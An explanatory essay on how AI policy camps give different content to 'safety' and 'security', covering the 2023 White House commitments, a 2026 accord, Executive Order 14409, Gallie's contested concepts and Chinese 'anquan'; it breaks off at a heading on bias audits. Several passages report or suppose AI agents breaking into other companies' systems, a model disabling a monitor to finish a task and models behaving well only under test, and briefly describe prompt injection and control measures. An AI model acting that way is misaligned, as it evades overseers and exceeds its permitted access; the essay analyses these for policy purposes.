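# How AI policy camps use the same words for different things

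## What it means to share a word but not its content

AI policy consists of the laws, government programmes and company promises that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Words such as safety, security, evaluation and transparency recur throughout it. People who want very different things from governments and companies all use these words, and they often sign the same documents.

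On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) gives the aim as moving toward "safe, secure, and transparent development of AI technology". Almost anyone in AI policy could endorse that phrase. A civil-rights advocate could endorse it and then ask companies to check whether a hiring tool scores women's résumés lower than men's. A researcher who fears that people will lose control of advanced AI would ask for tests of whether a model can copy itself to other computers. A defence official would want companies to keep their models away from foreign spies and tell the government what their tests find. An opponent of regulation could endorse the phrase because the commitments were voluntary,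 and would let each company decide what the words required.

In that phrase, "safe" is a label, meaning a word or name in a policy that people can support without saying what it requires. A label's content is what someone does under it, including which harms and systems they look at, which tests they run, who sees the results and what follows from them. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) similarly distinguishes the general concept of AI safety, on which people can agree, from the specific conceptions of it on which they disagree. Opinion polls can also measure support for a label. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026 worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. Those respondents could have had different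 harms in mind, as a parent might think of chatbots and an officer of cyber-attacks.

The 2023 commitments did have some content. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises under the headings of safety, security and trust. Under safety, the companies promised red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. The testers would check whether the model could help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hack, or replicate itself, and whether it showed bias or discrimination. Under security, the companies promised to guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to run it. Trust covered public reports, marks on AI-generated images and sound, privacy research and the protection of children. "Transparent" had no heading, and bias appeared under two. Every camp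 could find its concern somewhere in the text. But the companies promised "significant attention" to each item on the red-teaming list and ranked none above another, so the text left open which risks matter most, the question on which the camps differ most.

### The camps

Camps are loose groups that share priorities for AI policy, and four matter most for these words. The fairness camp is most concerned with discrimination, civil rights and present harms to people. Its members point to police and courts that disproportionately arrest and punish people of colour, hiring systems that mark women down, and low-paid contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, give these examples and largely side with the people who raise them.

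The catastrophic-risk camp's top priorities are mass-casualty misuse and loss of human control over AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) summarises the argument that humans could lose control. As systems become more capable, they will pursue longer-range goals without human supervision. Those goals may conflict with human interests, because training can instil a goal that the designers did not intend, and because gathering resources helps with almost any goal. For misuse, the Center for American Progress's summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report includes help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks among the risks.

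The national-security camp worries first about hostile states, criminals and strategic competition. Schneier and Sanders describe two versions of this worry, that terrorists will get hold of technologies of mass destruction and that the United States will lose an arms race to China. The light-regulation camp's top priorities are fast development and few legal duties for developers. President Trump promised on 29 September 2026 that he would "never stifle the growth of a technology" that will outdo the industrial revolution (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A US order of June 2026 applies the same priorities to the testing of new models. It relies on voluntary cooperation and rules out any reading that would create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to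 NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

There are other ways to divide the camps. Schneier and Sanders name three factions, doomsayers, reformers and warriors, and place much of the business opposition to regulation among the warriors. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sort experts by what they expect advanced AI to do. One doctrine, dominance, holds that whoever builds it first will gain overwhelming strategic superiority. Members of both the national-security and catastrophic-risk camps could hold that belief.

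People also belong to more than one camp. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for a slowdown in AI development, but on the day of Trump's promise he signed a voluntary accord with Trump that relies on self-policing. Trump talks of a race with China that has no second place. Yet *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes how his administration first gave companies a fairly free hand and then, in June 2026, issued an order on AI security and a national-security memorandum that were more cautious in tone. Research overlaps as well. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed work, found that work called AI safety addresses a broad range of concerns, well beyond the existential risks that dominate recent public argument.

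Schneier and Sanders cast doubt on the idea that the camps share words. They write that the camps "tend not to use the same words": one faction talks of safety, another of ethics or integrity, another of security and another of economics. That seems a fair description of each camp's favourite word in 2023. But a public document needs many supporters, so its drafters tend to put everyone's favourite word into one sentence, as the White House did two months before Schneier and Sanders's essay appeared. Once a word is in an official text or an institute's name, each camp has a reason to claim it or fight it. Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025.

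Some people understand "safety" in ways that none of the four camps mainly intends. Online platforms have long employed "trust and safety" teams. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) describes their work as protecting users from harmful people, behaviour and content, with close ties to content moderation. Someone familiar with that usage may take AI safety to mean what a chatbot will say to a thirteen-year-old. Someone who thinks the platforms removed lawful opinions may take it to mean censorship, and will hear a promise of more safety as a threat. The paper also reports on a meeting of more than 45 specialists, many from the open-source community, for whom safety depends on outsiders being able to inspect and modify a model. That view fits poorly with the 2023 pledge to secure model weights, although the pledge covered only proprietary and unreleased ones.

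### Four things that look alike

Disputes over a label can have several causes, and each needs a different remedy. One cause is vagueness, the lack of a sharp boundary. The White House applied the 2023 commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which left unclear whether they covered a model that beat its rivals at programming but lost to them at everything else. Drafters can fix this by setting a threshold, if they accept that it will be somewhat arbitrary.

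A word is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and focuses on settings without an adversary. On that definition, a terrorist who uses a chatbot to make a pathogen does not pose a safety problem. The White House, however, put biological weapons in the first item on its list of safety tests. Two officials who follow these different usages could agree on every fact and still argue about whether a company had neglected safety. They need to use two different words or state which meaning they intend.

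People can agree on what a word means and still have different priorities. Suppose both officials accept that safety testing covers both weapons and bias, but the company has time for only one set of tests before release. Their disagreement is now about how likely each harm is, how bad it would be and who would bear it, and a definition cannot settle that. Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, complained that scholars of international relations regularly presented such disputes as disputes about concepts, which made their concepts look more different than they were.

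The remaining possibility is that the word names an essentially contested concept, an idea the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) to describe words like "art", "democracy" and "social justice". People argue endlessly over the proper use of such words, and their arguments are respectable but never settle the matter. Here too the disputants rank priorities, but they build the ranking into the word itself. Someone who thinks bias matters more than weapons also thinks that a model that treats women unfairly is not safe, whatever other tests it has passed. *When I say essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) points out that people usually respond to conceptual disagreement by asking for sharper definitions or better data, neither of which will end a dispute over these words.

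### Gallie's conditions and the word "safety"

Gallie explained the idea with an imaginary championship. Teams continuously play a game like skittles, with no points and no referee. One team works on speed, another on direction, another on swerve or spin, and each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they believe it plays the game best. From this he drew five defining conditions. People must use the word to credit a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts. People must be able to rank those parts differently without absurdity. The achievement must be able to change in ways nobody can predict. And each party must know that others contest its use of the word, and have some grasp of the others' criteria.

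Gallie conceded that these five conditions do not separate a contested concept from a muddle in which people use one word for two things without noticing. So he added two more. All parties must acknowledge the authority of an original model, or exemplar, which each claims to follow. It must also be plausible that their competition sustains or improves what the exemplar achieved.

"Safety" in AI policy meets the early conditions well. Calling a model safe is normally praise, though a listener who takes the word to mean censorship rejects that praise and is no longer disputing what counts as safe. Safety also has several parts, as the 2023 red-teaming list shows, and the camps rank them differently. Finally, the concept is open to revision as circumstances change. After OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, the 2026 accord included a promise,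 quoted by The Straits Times, that AI tools would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

The camps less consistently recognize each other's uses of a word. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do, as Gallie required, setting out rival uses of "AI safety" and arguing for one that includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Most participants in policy debates don't attempt this, and Schneier and Sanders observed that the factions more often promote their views without acknowledging any alternative.

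The weakest point is the exemplar, the shared model that Gallie requires all parties to follow. Car crash tests or aviation might serve, and *AI Safety for Everyone* recommends grounding the subject in the wider study of technological and system safety. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, and trust-and-safety teams trace their practice to the moderation of online platforms. If the parties follow different models, they may not be arguing about the same concept, which is the objection Gallie added the condition to meet. Their competition might improve everyone's tests or merely divide the funding, and the sources include no measurements of whether it makes AI systems safer.

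Baldwin examined "security" in a similar way and concluded that it was a "confused or inadequately explicated concept", not an essentially contested one. The same is true of most uses of "safety" in policy documents, where most of the trouble comes from ambiguity and differing priorities. Gallie's description of an essentially contested concept fits better among researchers who argue openly about what the field should include. The difference matters in practice because a clearer definition can resolve confusion but won't settle a real dispute over the concept.

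### Six questions that fix a label's content

Asking people for a definition is a poor way to get that specification. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the manifest concept, which people believe they apply, from the operative concept, which governs how they use the word in practice. They argue that many safety researchers would endorse the broad definition if asked, yet treat work on bias or privacy as marginal.

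Baldwin proposed clarifying "security" by specifying security for whom, for which values, how much, from what threats, by what means, at what cost and over what period. Six similar questions can clarify labels in AI policy: which system, which harm, from whom or what, measured how, reported to whom, and with what consequence? They leave out Baldwin's cost and period, which still matter when comparing two policies, and add who receives the results and what the consequence is, on which AI documents differ a great deal. The table applies these questions to the 2023 commitments and to the accord that Trump signed in September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI.

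| Question | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Which system? | Generative models more powerful overall than any then on release | The companies' AI systems |
| Which harm? | Help with weapons, cyber-attacks, self-replication, bias and others | Hacking or unintended access; failure to work as designers intended |
| From whom or what? | Misusers, thieves, insiders and the model itself | Chiefly the AI systems themselves |
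| Measured how? | Red-teaming inside and outside the company, with no pass mark | Internal controls, which an external auditor assesses |
| Reported to whom? | The public, with room to withhold dangerous details; some sharing with governments and other companies | A committee of each company's board |
| With what consequence? | None specified | None in law; "morally binding", according to Trump |

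Both texts are voluntary promises about safety, but they differ in nearly every row. One easily missed difference is the audience. A civil-rights group could have read the reports that companies promised in 2023, while the auditors' reports under the accord go to company directors.

Not every use of a word needs all six answers, and a very broad answer can be as useless as none. Baldwin warned that if security means protection against threats to everything a state values, it is almost the same as national welfare and no longer helps anyone choose between policies. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety runs the same risk if a government uses it to set an institution's official tasks, because a small institute cannot work out what to test from the phrase "all harms from AI".

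The two texts are most alike in the last row, and critics of both focused on it. In 2023 Michael Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, objected that the administration had produced mostly nonbinding statements and voluntary frameworks, and said that going further would take an act of Congress (CNAS 2023). In 2026 Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans. Six weeks after the signing, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the administration had still not explained how it would monitor whether the companies kept their commitments.

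## Safety and security

The White House's 2023 commitments put testing for weapons risks and bias under safety, and the protection of model weights under security. Other documents divide these topics differently, and engineers, philosophers and politicians have each defined the two words in their own way. Some tasks, such as checking whether a model can hack, have switched between the safety and security labels, though the work itself has changed little.

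### Safety in engineering

The most exact meaning of "safety" comes from the people who write technical standards. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, is two international standards bodies' advice to those writers, and it defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm, which means injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A risk is tolerable if people accept it in a given context because of the current values of their society.

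A safe product can therefore still hurt people. People die in cars every year, but a car is safe in this sense if society accepts the remaining risk. The manufacturer identifies the likely users, including those vulnerable because of age, literacy or disability, and considers both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It then estimates the risk from each hazard and reduces it until it is tolerable. It changes the design first, then adds guards, then warnings, because guards can fail and people may ignore warnings. For a chatbot, removing bomb recipes from the training text would be a design change, a filter on answers would be a guard, and a notice under the chat window would be a warning.

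The word "tolerable" is hard to apply to AI because international efforts have not produced an agreed limit on risk. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) discuss a limit proposed for nuclear power by Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis. Starr's upper limit was about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk that people accept in routine living. He also thought that in a democracy technical experts should only measure the risk, and society should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over that decision while borrowing the vocabulary of safety engineering. Whoever should make that decision, a test result cannot show that a model is safe in Guide 51's sense until someone has decided how much risk is tolerable.

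Guide 51 also says standards writers should replace "safe" and "safety" with the objective wherever they can, because readers tend to take "safe" as a promise of no risk at all. For example, they should write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", and "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of "safe floor-covering". Electropedia, an online vocabulary for electrical engineers, adds in its entry on *safety* that the definition can change gradually or completely when the word is combined with another, as in "product safety" or "safety belt". "AI safety" is one such combination, and its meaning has changed a great deal.

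### How the meaning widened

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) applies an idea from the psychologist Nick Haslam to AI safety. Haslam used "concept creep" to describe the gradual widening of ideas about harm. In 1970s research, for example, bullying meant intentional and repeated aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The term later came to cover adults at work and people who shun a colleague, which Haslam called horizontal creep because these are new kinds of case. It also came to cover single or unintended acts, which he called vertical creep because they are milder. Starting from the engineering definition of safety, Fearnley and Habli find that AI safety has spread horizontally to systemic injustice and human extinction, and vertically to mental wellbeing.

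AI safety, in its broadest sense, means preventing any harm from AI. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included discrimination and bias under its principle of "Safe and Effective Systems", according to *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024). *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) reports that in November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris asked governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities. Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, at first took a similar view. Fearnley and Habli quote a 2024 AISI document that counted biased outputs and "systemic discrimination" among a model's safety-relevant properties.

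Others use "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophe. *Alignment and Safety, Part One*, an insider's account by a founding research director of AISI, traces this use to around 2015, when people worried about extinction adopted the term. The essayist thinks they wanted to make their concern respectable by grouping it with everyday problems such as self-driving car crashes. Some of them later popularised "AI existential safety" because the broader term had diluted their focus on extinction.

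Definitions of safety that count only catastrophes can set a very low bar. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines safety for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of what people can. It counts an AGI as safe if there is at most a 50% chance that releasing it kills more than a billion people. A system at that limit would expose the average person on Earth to at least a 6% risk of death, about 600 times Starr's upper limit for a year of nuclear power. The definition makes sense in an argument with people who expect everyone to die, but no regulator could use it to approve a product.

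Fearnley and Habli treat extinction as a new kind of harm, partly because the worry includes the loss of human agency. That is debatable, since extinction would plainly involve harm to human health. The novelty is mostly in the evidence. Engineers can usually estimate how often a valve will fail from past failures, but nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that escape control. Still, neither the fairness camp nor the catastrophic-risk camp can claim that its use of "safety" is simply the traditional one.

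The protection of children and other users fits that tradition better. Toy standards have long treated children as a separate group. Fearnley and Habli describe a subtler danger with chatbots, that a user may become emotionally dependent on a program that imitates friendship. Researchers have responded by proposing that safety tests measure effects on mental health. Laws seldom define psychological harm, so they are of little help to these researchers.

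Some of the proposed tests also cover offensive language, hate speech and sexual content. These tests are meant to protect users, but a critic who sees content moderation as censorship may accept the result and still read a high safety score as a measure of how much lawful speech the company suppresses.

### Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case for the broad meaning

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which of these meanings researchers ought to adopt. They defend what they call the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This defines a field of research, not a safe product, so someone could accept that studying biased hiring tools is safety research and still use Guide 51 to judge whether a particular tool is safe.

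They argue that the definition, though broad, still excludes much ethical work on AI. Some scholars ask who may legitimately exercise power through AI. Others argue that people deserve an explanation of a decision about them even if the explanation prevents no harm, or look for ways AI could improve political representation. Under the definition, none of this is safety research, because its aim is not to reduce harm.

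Two rival conceptions are narrower. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harms from future systems. The Engineering Conception includes only work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as listing hazards and estimating the risk from each. Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose among the three using conceptual engineering, a philosophical method for working out which version of a concept would best serve its purposes, whether or not people now use it that way. The purposes they name for a concept of AI safety are to explain why the field's central projects belong together and to help reduce the harm that AI does.

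They argue that the Catastrophic Conception leaves out too much to serve the first purpose. Most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models. Researchers try to trick a model, train it on human judgements of its answers, or work out what happens inside it, and none of these techniques applies only to catastrophes. Only a very small fraction of published AI safety papers dealt explicitly with extinction, according to Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*. The Engineering Conception, in turn, would exclude the philosophical argument that intelligent agents tend to seek power, and proposals to license the largest training runs, though both have long been part of the field.

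They argue for including work on bias partly because bias shares causes with other harms. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text it trained on, so someone who learns how to remove one learns something about removing the other. Some feared catastrophes are larger versions of harms that social researchers already study. AI-made propaganda, for example, might go from distorting one election to disabling democracy permanently. Discrimination is also a harm in itself, so work to reduce it meets the definition even without a link to catastrophe.

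For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects and chooses expert advisers only by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second does the same but considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering. The second and third will turn away some projects that would have prevented more harm than those they accept. On gatekeeping, they add that if two teams ran the same experiment on a current model, only the team that asserted its relevance to future disasters would be doing safety research under the Catastrophic Conception. A narrow definition would also let companies profess a commitment to safety while resisting rules on present harms.

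Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority in the broad community, and would still come first if it prevents the most harm. They suspect that it does not prevent the most harm, but this is a judgement about the facts and needs separate evidence. Based on their whole argument, they recommend that the two groups of researchers share conferences and journals, and that AI companies not keep an "ethics" team apart from a "safety" team.

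### The case for a narrow meaning

A defender of a narrow definition can question the comparison between the communities. The community with the broad definition does better because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that it ranks projects by the harm they would prevent, and the definition itself does not supply that ranking. A real funder comparing a small, disputed chance of mass death with discrimination that researchers can measure today may well choose to address the discrimination, because that is easier to justify to a board or a minister. Reserving a budget for catastrophe would guard against that bias, but a funder preoccupied with extinction might neglect discrimination, and the reserved budget should then go to discrimination instead. The argument supports naming the harm that a budget is for, but not giving either camp a special right to the word "safety".

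A stronger argument is that engineers have decades of practice in deciding how much risk of injury is tolerable, but nobody has an agreed figure for tolerable injustice, and many people would deny that there could be one. Fearnley and Habli point out that industrial standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, use the narrow definition, and that compliance often serves as evidence that a manufacturer has met its legal duties. If discrimination becomes a safety risk like any other, an employer can argue that its hiring tool is safe because it discriminates only a little. A civil-rights advocate therefore has good reason to prefer a right that the employer must respect. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that some scholars question whether fairness is a matter of measurable harm at all.

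The broad meaning also makes it harder to set priorities. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched "safety" to cover human rights and the UN's development goals, "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli, who take no side, see a benefit in the broad meaning, because developers then have to specify which harms a safety case covers. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

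The narrow definition excludes less work on bias than either side tends to assume. A diagnostic model that misses heart disease more often in women damages their health, so its bias is a safety fault under Guide 51. A hiring tool that rejects women's applications more often also wrongs them, but in a way the narrow definition doesn't cover. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and colleagues, 2025) reports growing pressure to broaden the definition from governments and researchers, who argue that preventing physical harm is necessary but not sufficient. The narrow definition works better for certifying products, because it comes with thresholds and established methods, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini's works better for deciding who belongs at a research conference. Problems arise when someone uses either definition for the other purpose.

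### What people secure, and against whom

Philosophers of AI have given less attention to "security", but its meaning varies just as much. In the technical sense, it means protecting the AI system itself. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* defines it as a system's resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. Defenders try to preserve confidentiality, so that outsiders cannot copy the model; integrity, so that they cannot alter it; and availability, so that they cannot shut it down. Attackers may slip false examples into the training data or hide instructions in a web page that the model will read (prompt injection).

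Another aim is to stop criminals and hostile states from using a model to harm others. Such misuse is hard to classify with definitions based on intent. If a fraudster has a chatbot write a thousand convincing fake bank letters, the fraud is intended, like the terrorist's pathogen, so it falls outside safety as *AI Safety vs. AI Security* defines it. But it is also hard to call it a security failure, because nobody attacked the chatbot, which worked as usual. The paper places misuse under security when an attacker tricks a model past its filters, but a model without filters can be misused without any trickery. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, which many governments use as a common reference, avoids the problem by counting malicious use under safety.

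In national defence, "security" means protecting the state, including its armed forces, secret networks and power grid. AI can be both a threat to these and a tool for guarding them. "Security" can also mean economic strength, for those who believe that a country is open to pressure if it depends on a rival for chips or AI models. These aims can conflict. If a government encourages its companies to publish model weights, they may win customers around the world, but foreign armies and criminal gangs can download the weights too.

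### Accident and attack: three cases

The technical difference between safety and security is whether an adversary is involved. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* illustrates this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message *m*, so Alice attaches a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number computed from the message by a public rule. Bob computes the checksum again from the message he receives. If the two numbers differ, he knows that something went wrong.

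The checksum does nothing against Eve, who wants to deceive Bob, because she can change the message and compute a new checksum to match. Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. Unlike noise, Eve adapts to the defence. This is the best reason for keeping "safety" and "security" as separate words, because a team that is good at finding accidental errors may have no protection against an opponent.

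A hiring tool that has learned from past decisions to prefer men is a fairly clear case of unintended harm, since no one attacked it and its designers did not want the result. Under the intent-based definition it has a safety fault, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini would agree that work to correct it is safety research. Under Guide 51 the bias is not a safety matter, because losing a job offer is not damage to health, property or the environment. If an applicant instead hides an instruction to the tool in the white space of a résumé, the employer has a security problem. If the employer chose the bias on purpose, the harm is neither unintended nor the result of an attack on the system, and the most useful word for it is discrimination.

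The theft of a model is a security failure under every definition of security. The thief has broken confidentiality, the company has lost valuable property, and the government may have lost a strategic lead. The theft is also a safety problem, because the thief can remove the model's refusals and run it where no one monitors it. The developer's earlier tests are then a poor guide to how the model will behave, because they measured it with its safeguards in place. If a team certified the model as safe without asking how well the company guarded the weights, its certification would apply only to the company's own copy.

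The distinction between safety and security breaks down when a model acts against its operator. Suppose a company lets a model use its computers to finish a programming task, and the model switches off a monitoring program that is in its way. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* classes misaligned objectives as a safety problem and lists only people and organisations as adversaries. The model's action is an accident in origin, because neither the developer nor the operator wanted it, but its effects are closer to those of an attack. A model that can recognise a test may behave well only while the test lasts, and checking for random errors will not reveal that. The operator needs to restrict the model's permissions, keep records that the model cannot edit and use a second system to watch it, much as a bank does with an employee it cannot fully trust.

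Whether people call an event a safety or a security problem also depends on whose computers are involved. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported that their agents broke into other companies' systems. The developers had to correct an unintended behaviour and would naturally file the event under safety, while the other companies had to repair an intrusion and would file it under security. If a regulator requires reports of "safety incidents" from some firms and "security incidents" from others, it could count such an event twice or miss it. Describing the event as unauthorised access by an AI agent avoids both errors.

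### Vance in Paris

By early 2025, the choice between "safety" and "security" had become political. On 11 February, Vice President J. D. Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series of international meetings that began with the AI Safety Summit in Britain. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance noted that an earlier conference had been named for AI safety and said that his own subject was "AI opportunity". He later said that no one would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States did not sign the summit's final statement.

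Vance objected to regulation that protects established companies and to control over speech. When a dominant firm asks for safety rules, he argued, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the firm. This is a reasonable question about any regulation, and it does not depend on what "safety" means. On speech, he accepted that the internet should be "a safe place" and counted protecting children from predators as part of safety, but he rejected stopping an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation.

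News reports made Vance's position sound simpler than it was. Deseret News (2025) wrote that he had deemed content moderation "authoritarian censorship". In the transcript, he promised that no one would turn American AI into a tool for authoritarian censorship, and he criticised European rules on taking down content in a separate passage. Supporters understood the speech much as the reporters did. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, praised the speech as a rejection of "speech-limiting" regulation.

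In the speech, Vance used different words for much of what other people call safety or security. His priorities had changed more clearly than his list of harms. He promised to protect American AI and chips "from theft and misuse", and to stop authoritarian governments from using stolen AI for surveillance and propaganda. He also wanted AI "free from ideological bias", and gave the example of an image generator that had drawn George Washington as a black man. Checking whether a model meets that demand requires measuring its outputs for bias, which the fairness camp had long asked for, though with a different bias in mind. Near the end, he added that concerns about safety had not all gone "out the window".

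*Alignment and Safety, Part One* explains why "safety" was open to this attack. Early work on the safety of language models focused largely on racial and gender bias, so opponents could dismiss the whole subject as "wokeness", including fears about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. The essayist belongs to the catastrophic-risk camp and so has a stake in this explanation, but it fits the speech, where the image generator is the only example of an AI product that went wrong.

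### "Innovation and Security" in Executive Order 14409

Sixteen months later, on 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not contain the word "safety", but NPR's headline called it an "AI safety order". All four meanings of "security" appear in the order, but not with equal weight.

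| Content of "security" | Where it appears in the order |
|---|---|
| Protecting models from attack or theft | A policy of guarding intellectual property against adversaries; protective conditions when officials get early access to a model |
| Stopping criminal and hostile use | Priority for prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers; tests of models' cyber abilities |
| National defence | Faster cyber defence of military and national-security systems |
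| Economic strength | The aim of "global AI dominance"; no authority for mandatory licences |

Most of the order's specific tasks concern defending computer networks. Within 30 days, officials had to prioritise defending military, intelligence and civilian government systems, and give bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities wider access to cyber-defence tools. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Another provision expands hiring of cybersecurity specialists. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) also puts stronger cyber defences first in its summary of the order. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack.

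The part about new models has the same emphasis. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision after consulting other officials. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order names only cyber ability for testing, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping people grow pathogens might not be covered. The order has no provision on bias, children or models that escape their operators' control. Its section on crime directs prosecutors to people who use AI to break into computers, but does not address cases where an agent breaks in without being instructed to.

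Some tasks stayed the same when the word changed from "safety" to "security". In 2023 the White House listed tests of a model's ability to hack among the safety promises, and in the 2026 order a test for the same ability is a security measure. Someone who fears catastrophe could welcome both. But the order leaves out the tests for biological weapons, self-replication and discrimination that used to accompany the hacking tests. "Innovation", the other word in the order's title, mainly means an absence of requirements. The opening section condemns "overly burdensome regulation", and the section on frontier models creates no duty for their developers.

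### Languages with one word for both

English has separate words for "safety" and "security", but Chinese usually uses *anquan* for both, with the meaning depending on context. German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* are similar. French has two words, but industries use them in opposite ways. In aviation, *sécurité* means safety and *sûreté* means security, while in nuclear power *sûreté* means safety. Guide 51, whose English title begins "Safety aspects", uses *sécurité* in its French title.

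The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that this ambiguity complicates the study of Chinese views on AI, because it is often unclear which kinds of extreme risk a speaker has in mind. A call for stronger AI *anquan* could refer to systems that escape human control, to hackers, or to threats against the state. Some translators write "safety/security" when the context doesn't show which is meant, but official titles seldom allow that. In September 2025, China's most influential AI standards body released what it calls in English the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks of AI. The English title encourages foreign readers to compare the framework with the work of Western safety institutes.

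Some observers outside China think the resemblance is misleading. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cites standards from the Cyberspace Administration of China, an internet regulator that it places directly under the Communist Party's propaganda department, and argues that key parts of the official idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The Strategist, published by an Australian security think tank, goes further, arguing that the Chinese government's definition puts the security of the regime above human wellbeing. These judgements concern the state's priorities, so they are compatible with Carnegie's finding that Chinese experts also take technical risks seriously. Because the same word can cover both regime security and technical risk, readers have to check a document's individual requirements to see which it addresses.

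This ambiguity can lead to disputes over international agreements. Suppose two governments promise, in English and in Chinese, to cooperate on "AI safety". The English-speaking side may expect joint tests for loss of control, but the Chinese text would equally cover cooperation against data theft, or against online content that a government considers a threat to public order. Each side can later accuse the other of breaking its word, even though the translation is accurate. Translation can also hide a change of label in English. When the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025, German readers would have seen *Sicherheit* both before and after. Guide 51's advice to name the objective works better across languages, because "tests of whether a model helps users to make biological weapons" means much the same in all of them.

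## Evaluation

Evaluating an AI system means testing it and reporting the result. Policy documents use the word for work that otherwise has little in common. New York City makes employers count how often hiring software selects people of different sexes and races. Researchers have had novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks to see whether chatbots help them produce a virus. US officials have compared Chinese models with American ones and written rules against political slant in the models that federal agencies buy. A government laboratory now scores models on how well they read scientific images.

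Official definitions don't always separate these activities. The British AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that by evaluations it meant "assessing the capabilities of an advanced AI system", but gave a study of bias as an example. Its staff described teenagers to a language model and asked for career advice. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian. The model was capable of recommending either career, and the study measured which one it tended to recommend. A definition based on capabilities doesn't cover that.

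Evaluations are easier to tell apart by what the testers start with, what they do, what they report and how the result can mislead.

### The bias audit

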